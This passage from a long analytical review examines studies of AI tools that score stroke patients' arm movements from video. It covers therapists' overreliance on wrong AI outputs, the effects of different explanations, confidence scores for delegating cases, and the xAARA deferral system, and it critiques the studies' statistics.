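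A high error rate makes overreliance easier to study. Five mistakes per therapist give 35 decisions on wrong outputs in each condition, whereas an AI that is right nine times in ten would make only about one mistake in eight cases. But the overall results cannot show whether the tool would help in a clinic, because they depend on how often the AI is right. Suppose that the AI raises a therapist's accuracy by 10 points when it is right and lowers it by 10 when it is wrong. Her accuracy would fall by 2.5 points on average if three in eight outputs were correct and rise by 8 if nine in ten were, even though she responded to the AI in the same way.

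She might not respond in the same way, because people who see an AI fail repeatedly may become wary of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that first built up trust in the AI. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. Therapists who have used a mostly accurate tool for months might also accept more of its errors than Lee and Chew's participants did.

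### Accuracy on the wrong outputs

Joint decisions were mostly less accurate than the same people's own first scores, with one marginal exception among the therapists. With so many wrong outputs, this is unsurprising. The changes on the wrong outputs alone are more informative (one point here is 0.01 on the usual F1 scale):

| Change after seeing a wrong AI output | Feature explanations | Features plus counterfactuals |
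|---|---|---|
| Therapists' accuracy | −8.6 | −2.8 |
| Laypeople's accuracy | −18.0 | −14.0 |
| Agreement among therapists | +1.4 | −7.9 |
| Agreement among laypeople | +8.0 | −15.3 |

Therapists resisted wrong AI outputs better than laypeople did, whichever explanation they saw. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that MIT researchers later found a similar difference between clinicians and non-experts in medical diagnosis. But the therapists still lost accuracy when the AI was wrong, even though they had committed to a score before seeing the AI's.

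Adding counterfactuals reduced the loss in accuracy by 5.8 points for therapists and 4.0 for laypeople. These differences could be due to chance, because Lee and Chew tested whether accuracy changed after participants saw the AI's output, not whether it differed between the two types of explanation.

With feature explanations, wrong AI outputs made therapists agree slightly more while their accuracy fell. This supports the earlier doubt about how the 2020 experiment measured benefit.

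When the AI was right, it tended to help. Therapists improved with counterfactuals (p < 0.1) and laypeople with feature explanations (p < 0.05).

### Better judgment or more doubt

Lee and Chew also counted final decisions, treating a decision as right if the participant accepted a correct output or rejected a wrong one. Adding counterfactuals had these effects:

| Change from adding counterfactuals | Therapists | Laypeople |
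|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 11 more, out of 35 | 28 more, out of 50 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 6 more, out of 21 | 4 more, out of 30 |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 |

The therapists rejected 31% more of the wrong outputs and 29% more of the correct ones. They seem to have doubted everything more, with little sign that they got better at telling good advice from bad. They still gained overall because most of the outputs were wrong. Laypeople targeted their extra rejections much better, rejecting 56% more of the wrong outputs and 13% more of the correct ones.

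A rough calculation shows how much the therapists' gain depends on the mix. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and therapists keep responding at these rates, adding counterfactuals changes the number of right decisions per 100 by

31(1 − *p*) − 29*p*

Counterfactuals would lead therapists to make more right decisions only if the AI were right less than about 52% of the time. If it were right 80% of the time, therapists would make about 17 fewer right decisions per 100 with counterfactuals than without them. That forecast should not be taken literally, because people would probably reject less from a better AI, and the 29% rate of extra rejections of correct outputs comes from only 21 decisions. If there had been three extra rejections instead of six, the threshold would be about 69%, which is still lower than the accuracy people would want from a clinical tool.

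The paper reports as its main result that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%. This figure is the net gain in right decisions for both groups together (29 of 136), so it subtracts the decisions people got wrong by rejecting correct outputs. Lee later attributes the 21% to therapists in his research statement, but their own net gain was 9%.

The counts also fit poorly with the changes in accuracy. Laypeople rejected 56% more of the wrong outputs with counterfactuals, yet their loss of accuracy on those outputs was only 4 points smaller. F1-scores and counts need not move together exactly, but this gap is very wide. Participants' first scores may already have been better in the counterfactual condition, before they saw any explanation. Or they may have rejected one wrong score and chosen another, for example by changing a 2 to a 0 when the reference score was 1. Either way, the counts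 would overstate how much the explanation helped. The before-and-after losses are a safer measure because they compare each person's own scores on the same videos, and they suggest a modest benefit.

### Slower, and less popular

Therapists took an average of 49 seconds per decision with feature explanations and 70 seconds with counterfactuals added. Laypeople took 63 and 80 seconds, and the average increase across all participants was 18 seconds. Some of the extra caution may have come from spending longer on each decision. To separate the effect of the extra time from that of the counterfactuals themselves, Lee and Chew would have needed a third condition with something else to read.

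Lee and Chew describe counterfactuals as a possible cognitive forcing function, an interface feature that interrupts quick judgments and makes people think. The idea comes from medical decision-making, and *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. In the online experiment, 199 people tried to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a pictured meal with a similar-tasting alternative. Some saw the AI's advice and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. These obstacles reduced overreliance without eliminating it, and people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Lee and Chew had participants decide first in both conditions, so any benefit from counterfactuals was in addition to any benefit from deciding first.

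The ratings followed the same pattern. Participants found the system more useful, less effortful and less frustrating with feature explanations alone than with counterfactuals, and were more willing to use it (all p < 0.01). They rated their trust at 74 out of 100 with feature explanations alone and 45 with counterfactuals, although the AI was equally inaccurate in both conditions.

But participants split evenly when Lee and Chew asked them to choose between the systems. The paper's table shows eight people preferring each system and one neutral, while the text gives seven for each and one neutral, which leaves out two of the 17 participants. One therapist found the feature chart faster to read, and another valued the counterfactuals as "a second view". The counterfactuals' poor ratings may be partly due to their format, since they were shown as text and the features as a chart. Lee and Chew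 suggest a visual version might do better.

They also argue that the lower trust score was better calibrated, because 45 is closer than 74 to the AI's true accuracy of 37.5%. This is doubtful, because a trust rating of 45 does not mean someone expects the AI to be right 45% of the time. The comparison also favours whichever explanation lowers trust more, since the AI was mostly wrong. If it had been right in seven cases out of eight, the rating of 74 would have looked better calibrated.

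A hospital that chose between these systems by questionnaire would pick feature explanations alone, and its therapists would then accept more of the AI's errors. That might still be the better choice for an accurate AI, if counterfactuals made therapists reject too much good advice. Ratings don't show which system leads to better decisions, and the same is true of therapists' preference for the full analysis in the 2020 experiment. Developers need to measure how often therapists accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, using an AI that errs about as often as the real one. Satisfaction still matters because therapists may not read an explanation they dislike.

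### Fuller explanations in the diagnosis of dizziness

Explanations can also lead people to accept more of a system's suggestions, as Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) had already found in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*. They asked seven clinicians, none of them specialists in balance disorders, to diagnose fictional patients with the help of what looked like a working system. The researchers had written its eight suggestions in advance and made four of them wrong. Four clinicians saw a full explanation listing the patient's history, symptoms and examination results, while the other three saw only the examination results.

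Clinicians who saw the full list as an explanation accepted a larger share of the AI's diagnoses, both wrong and correct, than those who saw the short list. They accepted 11 of 15 wrong diagnoses (73%) and 12 of 13 correct ones (92%), compared with 7 of 12 (58%) and 9 of 12 (75%) in the short-list group. The two groups made the right decision about equally often (57% and 58% of the time). Trust rose during the session for three of the four clinicians with the full list and one of the three with the short list.

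The full list contained only facts the clinicians had just typed in, so it could not have revealed a wrong diagnosis. It still persuaded people, and some took it as proof that the system was using current medical knowledge or reasoning as they did. One said, "I guess this thing knows more than me," before accepting a diagnosis. Another complained that the list only repeated what they already knew.

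With so few people, these percentages are only suggestive. One clinician in each group accepted all eight suggestions, and Bussone and colleagues did no significance tests. They also did not record what the clinicians would have decided alone, so the clinicians might have made some of these errors anyway.

The clinicians asked for other kinds of explanation, including signs that pointed against the suggested diagnosis and alternative diagnoses to rule out. Such signs are evidence about the patient, unlike Lee and Chew's counterfactuals, which describe what would make the model change its output.

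### What later experiments add

Later studies of other tasks mostly support the view that explanations affect how much AI advice people accept more than how well they choose which advice to accept. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice drawn from several kinds of data. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The higher acceptance of correct advice is a gain in accuracy, but the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice, so the experiment does not show that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

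Clinicians have been no better at spotting errors. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students examined chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation, and explanations in ordinary language led them to rely too much on the AI.

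An AI can also help without an explanation. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Seeing the AI's estimate cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding an explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant further improvement, and some sonographers did worse with the explanation.

Research on counterfactuals gives mixed support to Lee and Chew's idea. *Imaginative Thought*, a review by the psychologist Byrne (2026), reports that people tend to rate counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but that both kinds equally improve how accurately people predict an AI's next decisions. The ratings in Lee and Chew's study went the other way, but in both cases they were a poor guide to performance.

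Byrne also describes experiments in which counterfactuals made people more willing to follow an AI. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting a disease, and the AI then recommended the other one. About a fifth to a quarter switched after seeing just the recommendation. When the AI added that outcomes in earlier cases would have been worse under the participant's choice, between a third and nearly half switched. That counterfactual supported the AI's recommendation, whereas those shown to therapists described how the AI's score could change. Whether a counterfactual encourages doubt or acceptance probably depends on what it is about.

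Lee has since tried showing people the AI's record. In a study with 16 domain experts and 15 novices, an introduction to the system let participants explore examples of earlier patients and see how well the AI had performed on them. The share of decisions that participants changed to the right answer was 9.3% higher than without these examples. Showing where the AI tends to fail could in principle help therapists choose when to follow it. But judging the overall effect would also require the number of decisions that participants changed from right to wrong.

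Lee's current system still shows counterfactuals beside the three main features. The selected publications on his CV (Lee, 2026) include no repeat of the 2023 experiment, and it remains unclear how therapists would respond to these explanations from an AI that is usually right.

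## Choosing which cases to leave to the AI

In the experiments described so far, therapists saw an AI score for every video and decided each time whether to accept it. They could instead decide beforehand which videos to leave to the AI and score the rest themselves. This could save more time, but nobody would check the AI's scores on the videos left to it, so therapists would need to know which videos it tends to score correctly. Lee and his collaborators in Singapore studied how to give therapists that knowledge, and then whether the AI's confidence scores could help them choose.

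### What health professionals asked to know

Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about how to introduce an AI system to people without a technical background. Ten of the professionals were therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation. Each interview included a tutorial on how the system turns a recording into a score, which recordings it was trained on, and how closely its scores matched the reference therapist’s (F1-scores of 0.82 for range of motion, 0.79 for smoothness and 0.77 for compensation).

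The tutorial gave people only a rough understanding of the AI. The researchers showed them a new patient's measurements and asked them to predict the AI's three judgments. Of the 16 participants, three predicted all three correctly, nine got two right, two got one right and two got none right. The average was 1.8 out of 3, compared with the 1.5 expected from tossing a coin. People with more experience of technology did no better.

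The F1-scores meant little to most participants, and one asked whether there was an industry standard for a good score. Those who named a minimum accuracy chose between 80% and 90%. A speech therapist said 70–80% might be enough if therapists made the final assessment, but an AI working independently would need at least 95%. By that standard, this AI was good enough to advise a therapist but far from good enough to score cases alone.

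Participants wanted to compare the AI's accuracy with how often therapists agree with each other. They also wanted separate results for common symptoms, difficult tasks, borderline cases and less controlled recordings, such as those with another person in view. A therapist cannot decide which patients to leave to the AI from a single overall accuracy figure. Several participants asked for a trial period because they learn to trust colleagues by working with them repeatedly. Some wanted regular audits after the trial.

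The researchers also asked therapists which kind of explanation would be most useful when they first encounter the AI. Examples of similar patients received 36.7% of the preference, counterfactual explanations 35.0% and feature explanations 28.3%. These percentages are consistent with ten therapists each giving three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third. If the researchers counted this way, examples beat counterfactuals by one point out of 60.

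### Learning from similar patients

*Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024) describes a display built around such examples. It plots a new recording on a map beside the most similar recordings in the training data, five by default. The therapist can click on a neighbouring point to see images of that patient, or hover over it to see the patient's condition, how well the AI performed and how much therapists agreed. If the AI had often failed on similar patients, the therapist would have a reason to doubt its score for the new recording.

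Sixteen therapists scored eight videos with the feature chart alone and eight with the examples as well. They scored each video before and after seeing the AI's output, which was right for four of the eight videos in each condition. Their F1-scores (multiplied by 100) were:

| | Feature chart, before and after | Chart plus examples, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All videos | 81 to 78 | 86 to 84 |
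| AI right | 84 to 88 | 87 to 88 |
| AI wrong | 79 to 68 | 86 to 79 |

The AI made therapists less accurate overall in both conditions. When they had examples, wrong outputs lowered their accuracy less, but correct outputs also raised it less. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the losses of 11 and 7 points differed reliably. The therapists also started five points higher in the condition with examples, before they saw any AI output.

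The share of right decisions was nearly the same with the chart (88.9%) and with examples (89.6%). The 0.7-point gap comes from a single decision, although the paper's discussion reports it as 2.7 points. Therapists took 45 seconds per assessment with examples and 60 without. The system timed them from the start of the video to the final score, so these times probably leave out any time they spent exploring the examples beforehand.

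### Two ways to measure confidence

*Towards Uncertainty Aware Task Delegation and Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making* (Lee and Tok, 2025) examined how to divide work with the AI rather than how to introduce it. The study again used the drinking exercise, with judgments of range of motion and compensation, and compared two confidence scores.

One measure of the AI's confidence is the highest class probability. The neural network produces a raw number for each possible score, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If the raw numbers for scores of 2, 1 and 0 are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The AI gives the patient a 2, with a confidence of 66%. This confidence is often too high for neural networks, so the AI may be right less than 66% of the time when its confidence is 66%.

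The other is a distance score. Inside the network, each movement becomes a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with many dimensions. The software finds the average position of the training movements with each score (the class centres) and measures how far the new movement is from each. With *d* for the distance to one centre, *d*ₘₐₓ for the largest distance and *K* for the number of possible scores, the confidence is

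exp(1 − *d*/*d*ₘₐₓ) / sum of exp(1 − *d*ⱼ/*d*ₘₐₓ) over all *K* centres

Suppose a movement is 1 unit from the centre for a score of 2, 3 units from the centre for a score of 1 and 4 units from the centre for a score of 0. The bracketed terms are then 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the confidence in a score of 2 is 2.12 / (2.12 + 1.28 + 1), or 48%. The two methods can give very different percentages for the same movement, so a therapist can't read them on the same scale.

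### Setting a threshold

To delegate cases, the user picks a confidence threshold. The program then shows how accurate the AI was on held-out recordings where its confidence was above that threshold, and the user can raise or lower the threshold. Finally, the user looks through the assigned cases with their confidence scores and confirms which go to the AI and which need human review.

Delegation changes overall accuracy in a simple way. If the therapist leaves a share *c* of the cases to the AI, the expected accuracy is

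*c* × (AI's accuracy on those cases) + (1 − *c*) × (therapist's accuracy on the rest)

Whether delegation reduces accuracy depends on how the AI compares with the therapist on the delegated cases. Suppose a therapist would score 80 of 100 videos correctly on her own. She leaves the 50 easiest to the AI, which gets 45 right, as many as she would have. The total stays at 80, and she does half the work. If the AI got only 40 right, she would save the same amount of work, but there would be five more errors.

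In the published example of the interface, the threshold is 60%, and the program reports that the AI was right on only 54.55% of the cases above it. This is a good reason not to delegate those cases, and the user would not have known it from the threshold alone. But 54.55% is what 6 right out of 11 would give, and with so few cases the AI's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%. A therapist who moved the threshold to get a better figure would be responding largely to chance.

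Lee and Tok recruited 29 people and analysed 27, after excluding two for very short sessions or incomplete records. Nine of the 27 were therapists with more than a year in stroke rehabilitation. The other 18, called novices in the paper, were students and health workers with little or no such experience. One group explored thresholds before delegating, while the other went straight to the list of cases with a preset threshold of 40%. The paper reports 12 people in the first group and 15 in the second, but its percentages and list of participants both fit groups of 10 and 17.

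Every participant used both confidence displays, with 14 cases for each. They scored the videos alone, chose which cases to delegate to the AI, then reviewed its outputs and gave final scores. The AI was right on 10 of the 14 cases (71%), a more realistic mix than the 2023 experiment's three in eight.

Lee and Tok do not report how many cases people delegated or how often the AI was right on them. Their results concern final scores after people had seen the AI's outputs, so we can learn much more from the experiment about accepting advice than about delegation. In experiments on other tasks, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) tested experts at answering questions, who sometimes had to decide whether to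 let an AI act before seeing its answer. The experts missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7%.

### What changed after people saw the AI

Participants made the right decision in 66.1% of cases with numerical confidence scores and 74.3% with the distance display (p < 0.01). This is the paper's main result, and it amounts to 31 more right decisions out of 378. But the participants had already done better in the distance condition before they saw the AI's outputs:

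| Group and display | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, numerical | 67% | 66% |
| Everyone, distance | 71% | 74% |
| Therapists, numerical | 71% | 69% |
| Therapists, distance | 80% | 77% |
| Novices, distance | 66% | 72% |

About half of the 8-point gap was there from the start. After the AI's input, scores fell by 1 point in one condition and rose by 3 in the other, a difference of about 4 points. The reported significance test compares the final scores, so it does not show that these changes differ reliably. The therapists' starting scores alone differed by nine points, although the same nine people scored both sets of videos. With so few people, chance or a slightly easier set of cases could easily explain that difference.

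The paper also reports that people changed 40.5% of their decisions from wrong to right with the distance display, compared with 33.3% with numerical scores. These figures conflict with the starting scores, because people using the distance display were wrong on only about 29% of cases when working alone. Perhaps the researchers counted the two judgments on each video differently in the two analyses. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the before-and-after scores are easier to interpret.

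Most of the distance display's advantage in correct final decisions came from people agreeing with the AI when it was right. Of 270 correct AI outputs in each condition, people accepted 238 with the distance display and 214 with numerical scores. The distance display did not reduce overreliance, since people also accepted slightly more of the 108 wrong outputs, 53 instead of 49. Some of the agreement with correct outputs would have happened anyway, because people who had already scored more videos correctly would agree with the AI more often when it was right.

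The paper probably overstates the fall in underreliance (rejecting a correct AI output), which it reports as 20.9% of decisions with numerical scores and 11.6% with the distance display. Its categories imply that the AI was right on 77.5% of decisions in one condition and 74.6% in the other, but the study design fixed both at 71.4%. The researchers may have counted cases where the person and the AI gave different wrong scores as rejections of a correct output. If so, people rejected 56 correct outputs with numerical scores and 32 with the distance display, instead of 79 and 44.

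Even a reliable difference between the conditions would not show that distance is the better measure of confidence. The distance display also included a map, pictures of similar patients, and information about the AI's accuracy and therapists' agreement on those patients, any of which could have helped. Lee and Tok could have separated the effect of the distance score from these other effects by showing the score as a plain number, or by showing the class probability beside the same map and pictures.

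### Why therapists lost and novices gained

With the distance display, therapists alone were right on 80% of cases and the AI alone on 71%. Together they were right on 77%, or three or four fewer decisions out of 126 than the therapists alone. That difference is small, but the result shows no sign of complementarity. With numerical scores, they were right on 69% together, slightly less than either alone.

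Novices improved from 66% to 72% with the distance display, nominally better than they or the AI did alone. But copying the AI every time would have given them only three fewer correct decisions out of 252. With numerical scores they ended at 64%, clearly worse than if they had copied the AI. The paper describes the 3-point gain across all participants as complementary, but this average combines a loss among therapists with a gain among novices.

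Lee and Tok suggest that novices improved more because the AI influenced them more. The difference in starting accuracy could explain much of it without any difference in influence. The therapists' 80% and the AI's 71% are the figures in the earlier worked example, where a therapist had to favour correct advice over wrong advice by 1.6 to 1 to break even. For someone who is right 66% of the time, that ratio falls to about 0.8. If both tossed a coin whenever they disagreed with the AI, the therapist would lose about four points and the novice would gain nearly three. (This again assumes independent errors and a question with two answers.)

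A hospital could therefore see an AI help its students and wrongly conclude that it would help its experienced staff. Helping novices may also have little practical use if they would not normally score patients alone.

### The effect of exploring thresholds

Exploring thresholds made little difference to accuracy. With numerical scores, final accuracy was 66.4% for people who explored and 66.0% for those who did not. With the distance display, it was 73.6% and 74.8%. Lee and Tok credit exploration with reducing overreliance, because people who explored accepted wrong outputs less often, by 3.6 percentage points with numerical scores and 1.9 points with the distance display. For ten people, those differences are about five and three decisions. People who explored also rejected more correct outputs, so they may have trusted the AI less overall.

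People who explored thresholds also spent 285 seconds longer on the task with the AI than without it, although this difference was not significant (p = 0.07). Those who did not explore thresholds finished 82 seconds faster with the AI. Therapists nevertheless rated exploring thresholds as the most useful part of the system, at 6.0 out of 7. Of all 27 participants, 11 preferred numerical scores, nine preferred the distance display and seven had no preference.

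### Does distance find the uncertain cases?

Before the experiment, Lee and Tok tested five ways of finding cases that the AI is likely to get wrong. For each, they tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, replacing the AI's label with the therapist's for every case below the threshold and calculating the F1-score of the resulting mixture. The average F1-score across all thresholds was 93.6% for the distance score and 82.9% for the highest class probability. Lee and Tok conclude that distance is better at identifying uncertain cases.

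This test rewards a method for giving low numbers, whether or not it gives them to the right cases. In the distance formula, each bracketed term lies between 0 and 1. Confidence is highest when a movement sits exactly on one centre and as far as possible from all the others, which gives

highest possible confidence = e / (e + *K* − 1)

The model's maximum possible confidence is about 0.73 for two possible scores and 0.58 for three. With any threshold above that maximum, every case receives the therapist's label. Those labels are also the reference scores, so agreement is 100% by construction.

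With three possible scores, this happens at nine of the 21 thresholds, from 0.60 to 1. At the seven lowest thresholds, no case falls below the line, because the nearest centre always gets a confidence of at least one third. The result there is the AI's own F1-score, about 82%. Only the five thresholds from 0.35 to 0.55 depend on which cases the score marks as doubtful. The average must therefore lie between about 90% and 94%, however good or bad the score is:

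(7 × 82 + 5 × 82 + 9 × 100) / 21 ≈ 89.7

(7 × 82 + 5 × 100 + 9 × 100) / 21 ≈ 94.0

The distance score is probably no better than ranking the cases at random, which would average about 92% if the five middle thresholds replaced half of the cases on average. The published figure is 93.6%, but this is probably a mistake. Its components are 89.2% for range of motion and 94.1% for compensation, which have a mean of 91.7%, and the overall figure for every other method is the mean of its two components. The 93.6% is also higher than the separate results for patients (91.8%) and healthy people (91.5%).

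An overconfident network gives many cases a highest class probability close to 1. Those cases keep the AI's label at almost every threshold, so the average stays near the AI's own score. Halving every probability would raise the average above 90%, because no case could then exceed 0.5 and ten thresholds would replace every AI label. This would add no information, since the order of the cases from most to least doubtful would stay the same.

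*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) also shows, using a simulation, that a model's confidence scores can be poorly calibrated and still separate its right predictions from its wrong ones. The simulation compared two models with identical predictions and the same ranking of cases by confidence, but squeezed one model's scores into the range from 0.9 to 1. That model had an average calibration error of 0.45, compared with 0.02 for the other. Both models separated right from wrong predictions equally well, because this depends only on the order of the scores.

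The distance score has the opposite problem. Lee and Tok describe it as calibrated because the formula scales the distances and applies softmax. But with three possible scores, its confidence value can never exceed 58%. The AI is right roughly four times in five, so the distance score must understate the AI's reliability on average. The 40% threshold preset for the group that did not explore falls within the distance score's narrow range, but nearly every case would exceed it with class probabilities.

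Some of the other results do not fit the published procedure either. Replacing AI labels with reference labels can only remove errors, so no method should average less than its model scores alone. Yet one method averaged 72.9%, although its model alone scored 80.2%. The researchers may have done something slightly different from what they describe, and if so, the range of 90% to 94% would not apply exactly. Even then, the comparison would need to be repeated before anyone used it to choose a confidence score.

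### A comparison at equal workload

A fair test would make each method send the same number of cases to a therapist. For example, the researchers could send the 90 of the 300 patient videos that each method marks as most doubtful, then count the AI's errors in the remaining 210. The method that leaves fewer errors is better at that workload. They could then repeat the count for other workloads, since a clinic might have time to review half the videos or only a tenth.

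Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show how to combine such results into one number. For each share of cases the AI might keep, they count the errors among those cases and divide by the total number of cases, including those passed to a human. If an AI keeps 80 of 100 cases and gets eight of them wrong, this measure is 8%, while the error rate among the cases it kept is 10%. They then average the measure over all the shares. Changing the scale of a confidence score doesn't affect this average, so halving the probabilities would not improve it.

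Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, compared the same two kinds of score at equal workloads, using photographs of animals and vehicles. The AI made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. The table shows how many remained when it kept only the images it was most confident about:

| Images the AI kept | Errors by highest class probability | Errors by distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 48 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 157 |
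| 8,000 | 98 | 269 |
| 9,000 | 283 | 461 |

Distance did worse every time, and adding it to the probability-based scores made them worse too. Gogulapati trained only one network and used a simple distance to the centre of the predicted class, so this result does not show how distance would do on stroke patients. But results on medical images give little reason to expect it to do better. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores, including two that rely on distances, on six sets of medical images, and none consistently beat the highest class probability.

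Distance may be more useful for spotting a patient who moves unlike anyone in the training data. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that researchers mainly intend such scores for unfamiliar inputs, not for ordinary errors on familiar ones. This could matter in rehabilitation, where an AI trained on 15 patients will often encounter new patterns of compensation. Lee and Tok had healthy volunteers act out abnormal movements, and comparing the methods on those movements at equal workloads would be a reasonable first test.

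Even a fair comparison of the scores would overstate the benefit of handing doubtful cases to a therapist if it assumed that therapists always match the reference. The therapists in the experiment matched it on 71% and 80% of videos when working alone, and they would probably do worse on the doubtful ones. Testing the AI and therapists together would require the therapists' own scores on the cases handed to them.

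### Who should set the threshold

Establishing a safe threshold also takes many labelled cases. Gogulapati looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate below 5%, with 95% confidence across all the rules he tested. With 250 labelled images, he could accept about 71% of new images using class probability and none using distance. With 1,000, he could accept 85% and 62%. A single therapist is unlikely to have that many labelled recordings, and several recordings of one patient provide less information than the same number from different patients.

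This is an argument for setting thresholds across a hospital or several clinics instead of asking each therapist to find one. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US clinicians about AI that prescribes drugs without a clinician reviewing each prescription. Two thirds would not permit it unless the AI returned low-confidence cases to a clinician. They disagreed on who should choose the threshold, but almost 60% favoured a regulator, clinical board or joint body, and only 5% would leave it to AI companies. Prescribing carries greater immediate risks than scoring an arm movement, but in both cases whoever sets the threshold decides which errors a clinician has a chance to catch.

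## xAARA: an arm-test scorer that reports doubt and refers cases back

Ahmed and Rikakis designed xAARA to score the ARAT from video when its confidence is high and to pass the remaining cases to a therapist, which is called deferral. Lee and Tok instead let people choose which cases to leave to the AI. Ahmed and Rikakis's 2026 study used recordings of 105 stroke survivors, seven times as many as in Lee's experiments. For each task, xAARA gives the usual score from 0 to 3, a score for each phase of the movement, a list of faults and a measure of its uncertainty.

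### What therapists changed about the recordings

The group's first system filmed nine stroke survivors with two cameras, and therapists could not rate some of the videos consistently. *Data Acquisition Through Participatory Design for Automated Rehabilitation Assessment* (Ahmed, Guo and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the cameras missing angles that therapists needed and to research assistants cutting the videos into segments at inconsistent points.

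A therapist giving the ARAT moves around the patient and sometimes leans over to see the fingers. After watching several sessions, the team fixed three cameras to the test table and a fourth to the wall. Therapists controlled the cameras from a tablet during the test. Five clinicians tried this setup, and their comments led the team to magnify the view from the unaffected side by a factor of 2.5, because it shows how the hand meets the object. xAARA uses this view along with views from the affected side and from above.

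Therapists also said that they judge a task in pieces. For example, if the patient does not reach properly, the hand may be in no position to grasp. The team therefore divided each task into four phases: reaching towards the object, grasping it, moving it, and placing and releasing it. The clinicians proposed scoring each phase from 0 to 3, like the whole task (Ahmed and Rikakis, 2026, *A methodology for integrating AI into embodied human intelligence*). They suggested rating movement qualities such as hand opening only as appropriate or not appropriate, because the movements are too quick for finer distinctions. The final scheme has twelve of these yes-or-no ratings.

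This scheme can separate a patient who leans from one who is only slow, whom the ordinary ARAT score treats alike.

Clinicians recorded routine tests over six months, and the software analysed the recordings afterwards. Two of five participating therapists independently rated each recording, taking an average of 2.7 minutes per task. The hospital was using the cameras but not the AI's scores, although the 2026 methodology paper calls the project a 12-month deployment.

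### Better labels, more accurate scores

The most useful finding may be that more structured labels improved accuracy. Ahmed and Rikakis's software was 78.6% accurate when trained on ordinary scores from a single clinician, and the same software was 87.4% accurate when trained on the therapists' new, more structured ratings. The phase scores account for part of the gain, since accuracy was 84.1% without them. A team with a limited budget might therefore gain more from improving its labels than from looking for a better model.

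The size of the gain is less certain because Ahmed and Rikakis do not specify which labels they used to test the two versions. If they tested both against the new ratings, the version trained on those ratings had an advantage. If they tested each against its own kind of label, the new labels may have been easier to predict, because two therapists' combined judgment has fewer random errors than one therapist's.

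Elsewhere, the paper gives the same two percentages as the accuracy of a model with one kind of visual input (78.6%) and a model that combines two kinds (87.4%). This may be a coincidence, but if the figures come from the same runs, some or all of the gain could come from the second input rather than the labels.

Ahmed and Rikakis also measured how much uncertainty remained in the labels, using entropy. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one score and highest when it is spread evenly:

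entropy = −sum of (probability × log of probability) over the possible scores

With natural logarithms, the maximum entropy for four scores is 1.386. The average was 0.459 when one clinician scored in the standard way, roughly what 83% on one score and 17% on another would give. It fell to 0.147 when two clinicians reviewed recordings from several angles, to 0.036 when they also scored the phases, and to 0.004 in the full scheme, which corresponds to about 99.95% on a single score.

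The two therapists gave different scores on 13.7% of tasks, with a kappa of 0.748, although Ahmed and Rikakis conclude that the task score had become practically unambiguous. The entropy measures the certainty of a statistical model fitted to the ratings, so it can be close to zero even when the therapists disagree this often.

### From three views to 692 models

Once the software has located the body, hands and objects and found the phases, it describes the movement as a moving skeleton, as images, and as measurements such as joint angles. Its 692 models use different descriptions and views. Of these, 198 predict the task score, 62 predict the phase scores and 432 predict the movement qualities.

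The best single design summarizes each phase separately, using the skeleton and the images in two of the views, and learns how much weight to give each summary. A model that averaged the whole movement could miss a brief grasping problem between a good reach and a good release.

Surprisingly, a model that used only the measurements was more accurate (81.6%) than those that used the skeleton (77.5%) or the images (78.6%). A simpler system based on the measurements might be somewhat less accurate but provide a clearer explanation.

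### How often xAARA matched the therapists

The full system matched the therapists' consensus on 94.2% of 788 tasks performed by 88 patients, and on 81.3% of 2,701 phases. Ahmed and Rikakis kept each patient's recordings together when they divided the data for training and testing, so no patient appeared in both sets. Most of the system's errors came from confusing scores of 2 and 3.

This is a harder test than the group's previous one. *Automated ARAT Scoring Using Multimodal Video Analysis* (Ahmed and Rikakis, 2025) reported 89.0% accuracy for an earlier version that only had to distinguish scores of 2 from scores of 3. The study split 500 recordings from 50 patients at random, so recordings of the same patient could appear in both training and testing. The paper's title mentions a clinician study, but its conclusion describes that study as ongoing, and the paper gives only a preliminary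 agreement rate.

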